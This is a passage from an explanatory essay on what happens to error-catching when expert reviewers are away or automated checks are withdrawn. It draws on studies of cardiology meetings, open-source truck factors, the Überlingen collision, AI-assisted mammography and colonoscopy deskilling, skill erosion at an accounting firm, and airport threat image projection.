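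Whether Martin's trade is a good one depends largely on how soon somebody notices a fault and how easily they can undo the harm. A wrong football score is obvious to anyone watching the game, and the next update can correct it, so the trade may well be a good one for software like that. It is much worse where the people harmed cannot easily tell that the software is at fault, or where nobody in charge hears from them.

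MiDAS was software of the second kind. Reading its code line by line might not have helped, because the program applied the agency's rules and the rules themselves were at fault. Testing it against those rules would not have helped either. Monitoring would have been reassuring, because according to IEEE Spectrum, the agency called the system a success and its income from fraud findings and fines rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year. The automatic findings continued for 22 months.

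## What happens when a particular expert is away

Michigan's agency and Uber cut the number of people who checked. A team can also lose a check when only one reviewer is away, if that person knows or does something that nobody else does.

Suppose an engineer's job description says she reviews changes to a company's billing program. She also remembers that an odd-looking rule is there because a bank once rejected payments dated February 29, so she stops anyone who tries to remove it. Colleagues ask her about changes that the official process would never send her. She can delay a release even if a sales manager has promised it for Friday. A stand-in with the same title may lack her memory and authority, and colleagues may not think to ask the stand-in anything.

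When an expert reviewer goes on holiday, her reviews can wait until she returns, go to a less qualified colleague, or be skipped. Suppose 50 changes arrive during her two weeks away and two contain a serious fault. Suppose also that she would catch 80% of such faults and her substitute would catch 50%.

| What happens to the 50 changes | Serious faults that get through, on average | Delay |
|---|---|---|
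| They wait for her | 0.4 | Weeks |
| A substitute reviews them | 1 | Little |
| They take effect unchecked | 2 | None |

Holding work until the expert returns creates a backlog that outlasts her holiday, even though waiting looks like the safest option. If five changes arrive every working day and she can review six, she needs ten weeks to clear the backlog from a two-week holiday, unless she hurries and catches fewer problems. Some work can't wait, such as fixing a security hole or treating a heart attack. Informal questions don't go to anyone else because no system records them, so the colleague who would have asked her carries on without asking.

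### When the expert never comes back

It is hard to measure what a firm loses when someone resigns, because people often leave firms that are already in trouble. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger and Heining (2022) instead used German social security records to study about 34,000 small firms where a full-time worker under 65 had died unexpectedly. They excluded workers who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years. They matched each firm with a similar one where a worker of the same age and sex, with similar pay, had not died.

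After a worker died, coworkers earned about 0.6% more the following year and were more likely to stay. Over five years, a firm's remaining workers together earned about €3,300 extra, or 13% of the dead worker's annual earnings. The firms apparently paid more to keep people whom outsiders could not easily replace. If a firm could immediately hire an equally good replacement, a death would not change how much it needed the remaining staff, so their pay would stay the same.

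The average combines rises and falls in pay. Pay rose mainly for coworkers in the same occupation as the worker who died. When that worker was a manager or was highly skilled or specialised, pay fell for coworkers in other occupations. Economists would call the first group substitutes for the dead worker and the second group complements. If one of a firm's two accountants dies, the other becomes more valuable because the accounts still need doing. If the only engineer who can set up a machine dies, its operators become less valuable because they can produce less. Similarly, an author whose work needs one specialist's approval can get less done without that specialist.

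Pay also changed more where few people nearby worked in the dead worker's occupation. Deaths in specialised occupations accounted for this difference. A firm that loses a specialist in such a place has few possible replacements, so it depends more on its remaining workers.

Using a model of how firms set pay, Jäger and Heining estimate that replacing a worker costs about two years of that worker's salary, or about one year if some of the rise in coworkers' pay reflects longer hours. Estimates from employer surveys are usually about one month's pay, but they cover recruitment and training rather than the loss of a person's particular knowledge. Jäger and Heining's estimates depend heavily on the model, since the pay rises were far smaller. The basic finding is more robust because if coworkers had demanded more money over a workplace that had become unpleasant, for example, more of them should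 have left.

Wages can show that a firm found someone hard to replace, but the records contain no measure of output or quality, so they can't show whether more mistakes got through afterwards.

### The truck factor

Software developers have a blunter measure of dependence on particular people, called the truck factor. It is the smallest number of developers whose departure would put a project in serious trouble. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) estimated it for 1,932 popular GitHub projects in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*. Their program identified each file's main authors from who had created and changed it, then looked for the smallest group of people who were main authors of at least half the files. That group had one member in 57% of projects and two in another 25%.

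In 315 projects (16% of the sample), all the key developers left. Of these projects, 128 (41%) survived because at least one new key developer took over. In the other 187, about a tenth of the whole sample, no one replaced them. Work did not necessarily stop, since minor contributors went on making changes, but nobody had taken charge of a large part of the code.

A single person rescued 86% of the surviving projects. In just over half of them, all the rescuers had contributed before the key developers left. A large pool of contributors did not seem to help. The surviving projects had a median of 32 developers when their key developers left, compared with 47 for the projects that found no successor.

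Avelino and colleagues also surveyed the new key developers. Of the 27 who answered a question about obstacles, seven named lack of time and five named lack of access to the main repository. Those five could write fixes but had trouble getting them into the project because the people who controlled access had left. A company can avoid this more easily than a volunteer project because it owns the accounts.

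Some of these departures may have been long breaks. The researchers counted a developer as gone after a year without a contribution, but 18% of key developers had at some point gone longer than that without contributing and then returned. *Myth* (2024) describes an earlier study of 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break and 45% disengaged for a year or more. Developers who had abandoned a project had a 35–55% chance of coming back.

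The truck factor counts authors, so it can miss a dependence on one reviewer. Ten people may have written a program, but if only one of them can judge whether a change is secure, nobody else on the project can do that check when that person is away.

### Cardiologists at a conference

Short absences are much more common than deaths and departures, and some happen on dates known in advance. Thousands of heart specialists, for example, leave their hospitals every year for national meetings. In *Mortality and Treatment Patterns Among Patients Hospitalized With Acute Cardiovascular Conditions*, Jena, Prasad and colleagues (2015) expected more patients to die while these specialists were away. They used 2002 to 2011 records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, to compare patients admitted during two annual cardiology meetings with patients admitted on the same weekdays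 in the three weeks before and after.

Among high-risk patients with heart failure at major teaching hospitals, 17.5% of those who arrived during a meeting died within 30 days, compared with 24.8% of those who arrived on other dates. Of the 388 patients who arrived during meetings, 66 died, whereas about 96 would have died at the usual rate. Among patients with cardiac arrest, 59.1% of those who arrived during a meeting died, compared with 69.4% at other times. Death rates for high-risk heart attacks were similar (39.2% during meetings and 38.5% at other times), although doctors opened blocked heart arteries in 20.8% of these patients during meetings, compared with 28.2% at other times. Low-risk patients fared the same on all dates, and so did patients at non-teaching hospitals, which probably send fewer doctors to meetings.

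The researchers checked whether the result could be a coincidence. Patients' ages and other illnesses were similar on both sets of dates, and hospitals admitted them at the usual rate. Deaths among heart patients did not fall during meetings of cancer, stomach or bone specialists, and deaths from hip fractures did not fall during cardiology meetings. By 90 days, however, the differences were slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant.

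Jena and colleagues offer three explanations. The doctors who stay behind may differ from those who travel. Doctors may also treat frail patients less aggressively during meetings, which would help if some of the usual procedures do more harm than good. Or hospitals may postpone routine work, leaving more time for the sickest patients.

Less aggressive treatment could explain the improved survival, but the evidence is indirect. Survival improved for patients with heart failure and cardiac arrest, yet the researchers found no significant change in the procedures they could measure for those patients. Procedures did become rarer for heart attacks, where survival did not change. The cause could be among the many decisions that insurance records leave out, such as which drugs doctors gave in the first hours.

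A follow-up, *Acute Myocardial Infarction Mortality During Dates of National Interventional Cardiology Meetings* (Jena, Olenski and colleagues, 2018), was better able to separate the explanations because it studied a meeting mainly for the cardiologists who open blocked arteries. This time, heart attack patients at teaching hospitals died slightly less often during the meeting, though the result was only just significant. They were as likely as usual to have their arteries opened, so fewer procedures cannot explain the difference. The improvement was greatest among patients with the less urgent type of heart attack who did not have the procedure, of whom 16.9% died, compared with 19.5% on other dates.

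The absent cardiologists had published three times as many papers as those who stayed, and opened arteries in more heart attack patients each year (86 compared with 63). In Miller's *When the Doctor’s Away*, an article from Harvard Medical School, Jena suggests that the doctors who stayed may have been better at other parts of care, such as choosing drugs and noticing other illnesses. That is plausible, but the researchers inferred who had travelled from gaps in billing and did not observe how the two groups' care differed.

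Researchers elsewhere have made similar comparisons. *In-hospital mortality and treatment patterns in acute myocardial infarction patients* (Mizuno, Kunisawa and colleagues, 2016) covers Japanese hospitals. *Aus study links medical conferences to hospital deaths* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on patients in New South Wales during Australia's largest cardiology meeting. The table shows the share of heart attack patients who died in each comparison.

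| Heart attack patients | Meeting dates | Other dates | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| US teaching hospitals, high-risk patients, 2002–2011 | 39.2% | 38.5% | No |
| US teaching hospitals, 2007–2012 | 15.4% | 16.7% | Barely |
| Japan, 2011–2013 | 7.4% | 8.5% | No |
| New South Wales, 2003–2021 | 11.3% | 9.7% | Yes |

(The Japanese figures count deaths in hospital, and the others count deaths within 30 days.)

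The Australian cardiologists who did the study suspect that thin staffing delayed treatment, or that doctors followed the best evidence less closely without senior colleagues. They stress that they can't prove either explanation. The gap had closed by six months.

For injured patients, the effect of surgeons' absence may depend on the hospital. *The conference effect* found no overall change in US trauma deaths during surgeons' meetings. But at hospitals without trauma verification from the American College of Surgeons, the odds of death rose by 20%, and predicted deaths from penetrating injuries rose from 12% to 16%. *Mortality in trauma patients* found no significant change in Japan. The US increase appeared only when the researchers divided the hospitals into groups, so it needs confirmation.

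These results fit the idea that an absence matters less than who covers for it. Mizuno and colleagues found that some Japanese hospitals with few staff treated no heart attacks on meeting dates, so patients may have gone to hospitals with more staff and better results. Work can therefore move to a better substitute as well as a worse one. Cardiologists mostly treat patients rather than review other people's work, so the studies provide little evidence about missed errors, but they do undermine the assumption that work suffers whenever the most eminent person is away.

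### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, the only air traffic controller working in Zurich was also covering for an absent colleague when two aircraft collided near the German town of Überlingen. All 71 people aboard died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators.

A Boeing 757 carrying cargo to Brussels and a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona were approaching each other at the same height. The Zurich control centre had two controllers on duty, but one was resting and the other was covering two workstations. Maintenance had degraded both the system that warns controllers of conflicts and the telephones that neighbouring centres could have used to reach Zurich. The controller noticed the conflict so late that when he told the Tupolev to descend, he could no longer ensure the required distance between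 the aircraft.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, an automated system that detects nearby traffic and tells pilots to climb or descend. It told the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended. The Boeing's crew reported their descent to Zurich 13 seconds before the collision.

The Boeing's copilot also left his post that night. He was flying, but handed control to the captain and left for the lavatory 12 seconds before the first TCAS warning. The captain had confirmed aloud that he was taking over. About two seconds after the TCAS instruction to descend, the crew switched off the autopilot and began descending. The copilot's absence seems to have done no harm, because the captain was qualified, knew that he had the job and had no second workstation to watch.

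The BFU named the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS instruction as the immediate causes. It traced the late reaction to a management failure at Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation company, which had "tolerated for years" that only one controller worked during quiet periods at night while the other rested. It traced the descent to incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS, which left doubt about whether the controller or the machine had the final word. Skyguide accepted that it had not properly run its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

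Years of uneventful nights are weak evidence that one controller is enough. Suppose the second controller is essential on one night in 1,000. The centre would still have a 69% chance of going a year without such a night (0.999³⁶⁵) and a 33% chance of going three years. Managers could easily take that record as proof that working with one controller was safe.

Quiet hours are a natural time for both maintenance and rest, so a colleague and an alarm are more likely to be missing at the same time. An organisation that treats these absences as independent will underestimate how often they coincide. A second controller might also have missed the conflict, but the first would have had only one workstation to watch.

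### AI in place of the missing specialist

Many workplaces have no specialist in the first place. For example, general radiologists read about 70% of screening mammograms in the United States, and they find fewer cancers than colleagues with extra training in breast imaging. A paper published in *Radiology* on July 21, 2026 tested whether AI could close that gap. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) summarises the results. *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance* (McCabe, Louis and colleagues, 2025), an earlier summary by the researchers, describes the method in more detail.

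The study covered 577,742 mammograms read by 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists at 109 sites. The researchers compared readings from September 2021 to May 2022, before the sites had the AI software, with readings from August to December 2022. The software marked and rated suspicious areas while the radiologist read the scan.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 scans, general radiologists | 3.76 | 4.99 |
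| Cancers found per 1,000 scans, breast specialists | 4.47 | 4.76 |
| Women recalled, general radiologists | 9.06% | 10.40% |
| Recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis, general radiologists | 3.38% | 3.89% |

General radiologists found about a third more cancers with AI, and no longer differed significantly from specialists who also used it. The specialists' own improvement was not statistically significant. With AI, there were about 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer found. A larger share of recalls led to a diagnosis, so the radiologists were not simply recalling more women at random.

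When two periods are compared, other changes can look like an effect of the software. The specialists' detection rate rose by 6% while the general radiologists' rose by 33%, which suggests that a trend common to both groups could explain only a small part of the general radiologists' gain. The researchers had no data on interval cancers, so they could not count the cancers that each group missed. The Swedish trial of AI-supported screening did count interval cancers, and it assigned women to the two methods at random.

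The lead author, Matthew McCabe, is a clinical data scientist at DeepHealth, which makes and sells the software and so had a direct interest in the result. An announcement on the company's website, *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), presents the findings as a way to extend specialist expertise to more sites.

Specialists were still involved in the process. If a radiologist decided not to recall a woman but the software flagged her scan as suspicious, the scan went to a breast imaging expert in an additional step called Safeguard Review. The general radiologists' results therefore include some help from the specialists whom the AI was supposed to make less necessary. Radiologists also knew about this step, which may have changed how readily they recalled women. An editorial published with the paper questioned how efficient the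 extra review was.

The most useful thing about the design may be that a clinic with no breast specialist could send a small number of doubtful scans to one elsewhere, instead of trying to hire one when few are available. But the software alone may not produce the same results. The published comparison evaluates the marks and the expert review together, so it cannot show how many of the extra cancers general radiologists would have found without the experts.

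Mammograms also suit this kind of help because most of the evidence is in the image. An AI reviewer that replaced the billing engineer could read every line of the program and still approve the removal of the February 29 rule if nobody had written down why the rule was there. Even if the AI flagged the change, the release would go ahead on Friday unless the company had given the AI the power to stop releases.

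## What happens when the automated check is withdrawn

Software that stands in for an absent specialist can also become unavailable, for example when a company drops a product or a server fails. People then have to do the checking themselves. They may find that they can no longer do or judge the task after leaving it to automation, a loss known as skill erosion. Bainbridge predicted this for plant operators in 1983. Researchers rarely get to observe it in a working firm, because few firms want clients to know that their experts have lost some of their skills.

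### An accounting firm changes its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. Some of its accountants recorded how clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and vehicles, lost value each year. The work is difficult because the country's tax rules and accounting rules treat this depreciation differently, and the differences build up from year to year. If nobody adjusts for them, the accounts can develop a large mismatch that is hard to trace.

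Until 2008 the accountants did much of this by hand. The firm then bought a specialised program that calculated the depreciation, kept up with changes in the law and produced finished tax reports. It worked well, but in 2015 managers replaced it with a general accounting system because they wanted the whole firm on one platform. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

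Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the old program used to do it automatically. One accountant said they hadn't known it needed doing. The only colleague whose job was to keep the others' knowledge up to date had left soon after the decision to drop the program. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's maker to trace the missing sums and correct the reports.

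The researchers discovered this by accident in November 2016, when they were interviewing accountants about automation and three experienced ones said they were struggling to do fixed-asset work without the program. The study drew on 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at the firm, two at the software company and one at the national association of accounting firms. Only four of the 16 had lost the skill, and nobody had tested their skill before or after, so the evidence is largely what people remembered. But their accounts agreed, and people are less likely to misremember complaints from clients and the tax agency than a gradual change in their own ability.

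### How the skill slipped away

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues identify three kinds of attention that had kept the accountants competent, all of which weakened while the program was in use:

- **Activity awareness** means following the steps of the work. The program could explain how it had processed the data, but the accountants rarely looked.
- **Competence maintenance** means keeping up with the rules. One accountant recalled tuning out during internal training, because the program already took the new rules into account.
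- **Output assessment** means checking the reports before they go to the tax agency. The accountants came to submit them unexamined. When the agency had questions, one accountant pasted in the answers that the program suggested.

Assessing output is a reviewer's job in the strict sense, but someone who doesn't know the steps or the rules can hardly do it. When the head of the unit asked an accountant where certain figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report.

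The researchers explain the decline with a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden". One example is a tired person who drinks coffee instead of sleeping more. An accountant can make a hard task easier by practising it, which takes a long time, or by handing it to software, which helps at once. The quick remedy then undermines the slow one:

1. The accountants hand the work to the program, and their burden falls.
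2. Nothing goes wrong, so they stop worrying about how the program does it.
3. They pay less attention to the steps, the rules and the reports.
4. They forget what they knew and don't learn what has changed.
5. The work would now be harder to do by hand than before, so they have more reason to rely on the program.

The managers were part of a second feedback loop. Because the program saved time and caused no visible trouble, they saw no need to enforce training. They encouraged most of the accountants to attend outside courses but didn't require it, and they never tested anyone's skills. The program also removed a source of correction, because the tax agency almost stopped asking questions about the reports. Before the program arrived, the reports had often contained errors or unclear points, and the accountants had routinely answered the agency's questions about them.

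This account is a plausible reconstruction. The researchers chose Senge's pattern while analysing the interviews, and they say they cannot tell exactly when the skills were lost. The program offered good explanations for seven years, so the case does show that such explanations are not enough to preserve skills. The researchers think the explanations may even have encouraged reliance on the program, because the accountants knew they could look things up if needed.

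To recover, the accountants studied the program's manual, opened old client files in an offline copy and took apart its spreadsheets to work out how it had calculated depreciation. They read the tax law and asked colleagues in other departments. Managers ran workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write their own manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. The firm then tried to automate some of the repetitive work again, but expected the accountants to understand it. Much of this recovery depended on the old program's files and on its maker's consultants, so a firm whose supplier had gone out of business would have had a harder time.

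### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

A study of Polish doctors provides counts, whereas the accounting case relies on recollections. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres that began using AI in late 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. After introducing it, the centres used it on some dates and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations from about three months before the AI was introduced with those from about three months after.

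| | Before AI | After AI arrived, switched off | After AI arrived, switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This was a drop of about a fifth from the original rate, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives it as 6%. At the original rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later examinations, but they found them in 145. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

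The finding drew attention partly because the 19 doctors were so experienced. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had worked for an average of nearly 28 years. That experience is also a reason to doubt that they had lost a skill, since it would be odd if a few dozen examinations with AI undid decades of practice. The 734 examinations with AI average about 39 per doctor, or about 60 if the first 100 examinations at each centre, which the researchers left out, had all used AI too. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without AI, which would be a change in attention more than in ability.

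The drop may also have other causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the rise to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. If so, the doctors may have swapped one kind of work for another without doing much more in total, though the mix of patients would have changed.

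The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. The researchers couldn't fully adjust for why patients had come, because the reason was unknown for more than a third of them.

Most of the fall also came from a few doctors. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, which implies that the five women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. The centres with the highest initial rates also fell furthest. Unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average even when nothing has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the result. Doctors also found fewer adenomas than before in examinations with AI,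 though that difference was not significant, so something may have lowered detection on all days.

In many trials, the same doctors work with AI on some days and without it on others. If using AI makes them worse at working without it, these trials exaggerate its benefit. In principle this also applies to the Swedish mammography trial, whose radiologists alternated between reading with and without AI.

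### Replies and later trials

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who can rely on AI to spot growths may put less effort into watching each frame and more into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or misleading. The distinction is reasonable, but the Polish study didn't measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that trials must now establish whether the effect is real.

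One such trial, published in June 2026, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 mm across.

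| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors did significantly better with AI. Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate at the start. The less experienced doctors' rate appeared to rise by more than four points over that period, mostly because the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did few examinations in the last phase. This gain almost vanished once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one.

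Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. A Japanese study counts against that explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), one hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. Over that time, though, doctors may have improved through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a small loss.

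Two features of the Norwegian trial could also make a loss of skill hard to see. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial also left out polyps under 5 mm, while the Polish drop was in adenomas overall, with no change in the advanced ones. Later studies have not confirmed the Polish result, so for now it is only a warning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way.

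### Lost, never learned or slow to return

People often use "deskilling" for three different effects, which look the same on the first day without the tool.

| | Could the person once do the work alone? | What should happen after the tool goes |
|---|---|---|
| Skill lost | Yes | Performance stays low until the person relearns the work |
| Skill never learned | No | Performance stays low until the person learns it for the first time |
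| Attention slow to return | Yes, and still can | Performance recovers as the person starts looking again, without retraining |

Comparing averages before and after cannot separate them. Separating them requires testing the same people before they use the tool, just after they lose it, and again some weeks later.

At the accounting firm, an accountant with long experience of fixed assets had forgotten how to do parts of the work. Two colleagues who had joined the department at around the time the program arrived knew the standard cases but had never learned the finer points, because the program handled those.

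Experiments on learning show that people who lose an AI assistant can do worse than people who never had one. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults a series of fraction problems. For the first 12, some of them had an AI assistant that already had the answers. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had lost the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had worked alone throughout.

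Part of that gap came from how the researchers selected people. They excluded anyone who solved too few of the early problems or failed an attention check. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, since weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. In a second experiment, the researchers selected people using a test taken before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%. It was still significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

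How people had used the assistant seemed to affect how well they did without it. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. The groups had started with similar scores, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may have been more eager to learn.

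These adults had studied fractions at school, and a session lasted about 15 minutes, so they can't have forgotten much. They missed practice that the others got, and some seem to have become more willing to give up. The test came right after the assistant was removed, so it can't show how long that effect lasts. Liu and colleagues also cite longer studies. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse afterwards without it, though a version that acted more like a tutor did less harm. Barcaui (2025) found lasting losses among undergraduates after coursework with AI.

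Nobody yet knows whether the same happens to reviewers in training. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. Trainees and other less experienced doctors found more adenomas with AI, but the review lists how they later perform without it as the priority for research. The Norwegian trial can't answer this question, because even its less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, so none of them learned the job with AI from the start.

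The clearest evidence that attention returns slowly is still the 1993 gauge-watching experiment. People who had relied on a consistent program did not fully recover in the 20 minutes after it stopped, though they had used it for less than two hours, too short a time to forget how to read a gauge. The Polish doctors may have had a similar problem, since they had AI on some days and not on others. In a separate experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI assisted them.

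### When the service goes down

Most withdrawals are shorter and less deliberate than the accounting firm's. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) lists 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026. Of these, 709 lasted between an hour and a day and could have affected programmers. They occurred at 17 companies that make general-purpose models, an average of about two a month for each company.

Wu then examined people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both the release of new programs and the trades that existing ones make. On the day of an eight-hour outage, about a third fewer traders than usual released a new program. Releases were again a third below normal two days later and rebounded the day after that. Programs already in operation kept trading as usual, so the traders evidently used AI to write their software but not to run it.

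Those who paused may still have been able to write the code themselves, since someone who expects the service back by evening may do better to wait. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) on customer-support agents who had become faster over several months of using AI and hardly slowed down when it failed. They had apparently learned from its suggestions rather than losing skill. Support agents answer many similar questions, so a good answer is worth remembering, while a new trading program may need code its author has never written before.

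An earlier test came in spring 2023, when ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of Italian GitHub users, found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of their work, and less experienced programmers improved. However, users resolved fewer of the reported problems in their projects. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few people could have come to depend on it as programmers now depend on coding agents.

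None of this research counts the faults that get through when an AI reviewer is down, and output is a poor substitute for that count. A team that skips the check during an outage can keep up its usual output, while a team that stops and waits will look worse by that measure, though it may be safer. One advantage of an outage over a silent alarm is that everyone can see the tool is gone.

### When losing a skill does no harm

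Losing a skill is often acceptable when a better tool replaces it. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the examples of handwriting, which typing largely replaced, and changing gears by hand. Practising a skill that nobody needs takes time away from practising useful ones.

A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of faults alone. With AI the reviewer catches 85%, but after relying on it for a while would catch only 60% without it. If the AI is available for a share *s* of the work,

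average share caught = 85% × *s* + 60% × (1 − *s*).

The average is higher than the original 70% whenever the AI is available more than 40% of the time. If the AI is available 99% of the time, the average is 84.75%, which is 0.1 percentage points lower than if the reviewer's own skill had stayed at 70%.

However, a reviewer also needs the skill when the AI is on, to notice when it is wrong, and the calculation leaves this out. If the erosion affects that judgement too, the 85% will be lower on every day that the AI is working.

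Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that skill erosion becomes a problem when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand. The accountants were in this position well before 2015, because they were legally responsible for reports they could no longer judge. They had stopped checking the reports, so they were poorly placed to know whether the program was right. One of them insisted there had been no danger, because the program "worked. It worked!" Nothing in the case contradicts this, and one could argue that the managers did the damage by removing a good program. But the firm had also come to depend on a supplier that could raise its prices or close.

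Drivers of automatic cars are in a different position because nobody asks them to certify the gearbox. The accounting firm could have moved closer to that position by paying the software company to prepare the reports and accept liability for them. Instead, the firm remained responsible for the reports but let its staff lose the knowledge needed to prepare them.

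## Ways to keep a reviewer checking

The accounting firm's managers did not discover that their staff could no longer judge a depreciation report until clients and the tax agency complained. They could have found out years earlier by occasionally planting a known mistake, called a seeded error, in a report and seeing whether anyone caught it. Seeding is one of several ways to keep a reviewer alert, and each acts on a different cause of complacency.

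| Remedy | Cause it acts on | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Reviewers stop expecting faults | Field data for measuring reviewers, mostly laboratory data for improving them |
| Feedback and accountability | A missed fault costs the reviewer nothing | Laboratory |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | The AI's answer steers the reviewer | Laboratory |
| Training with failures | The reviewer has never seen the system fail | Laboratory |
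| Rotation and time limits | Attention fades in long sessions | Field |
| Sending only doubtful cases to people | Sound items swamp the faulty ones | Randomised trials in breast screening |

### Fake threats in real luggage

Many airports seed errors with threat image projection (TIP), which adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of results from one European airport, where 728 security officers saw 1.2 million fake threats. The system works as follows:

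1. The software picks a small share of bags (2.9% at this airport) and adds a fake threat from a library of about 1,000 images.
2. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the software had added a fake.
3. If it had, the officer examines the same bag again without the fake. If it had not, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.
4. If the officer does not react in time, a message announces the miss, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain.
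5. The software records a hit or a miss, and the share of hits becomes the officer's score.

Officers know that the system is testing them, but not which bags contain a fake. The European Union requires extra training for those who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise officers for their scores. In the United States, managers must review the scores every month and send low scorers for remedial training, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The pass mark is secret. GAO also found that some airports had not sent complete results to the national database, which made the data less useful for improving training. The government issued new procedures that October.

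### Do the fakes help officers find real threats?

The European airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags, and officers caught 79% of these. An officer's odds of catching an item were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in TIP score, so the scores help identify who would find a real bomb.

Average scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether officers had become more skilled or had learned to recognize the pictures, so the rise doesn't show that TIP improved their detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted TIP, compared with airports that had not, but they note that a direct benefit is hard to confirm because performance data on the system are classified.

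Their own laboratory experiments support one, within limits. In the last experiment, 81 students searched displays of letters for a T or an O, both rare. When the researchers mixed 50 seeds into 150 ordinary displays, students found 74.4% of the real targets, up from 68.7%. Most of the gain came from the letter that appeared in 80% of the seeds, whose detection rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The other letter's rise from 66.9% to 69.9% could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the seeds.

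Eye tracking suggests this happened because students looked first at items resembling the letter they had seen most often in the seeds, not because they looked at more items before giving up. A bank that seeds only arithmetic slips should therefore not expect its staff to get better at spotting forged signatures. The seeds made up a quarter of what the students saw, far more than at the airport, so a real programme may have a weaker effect.

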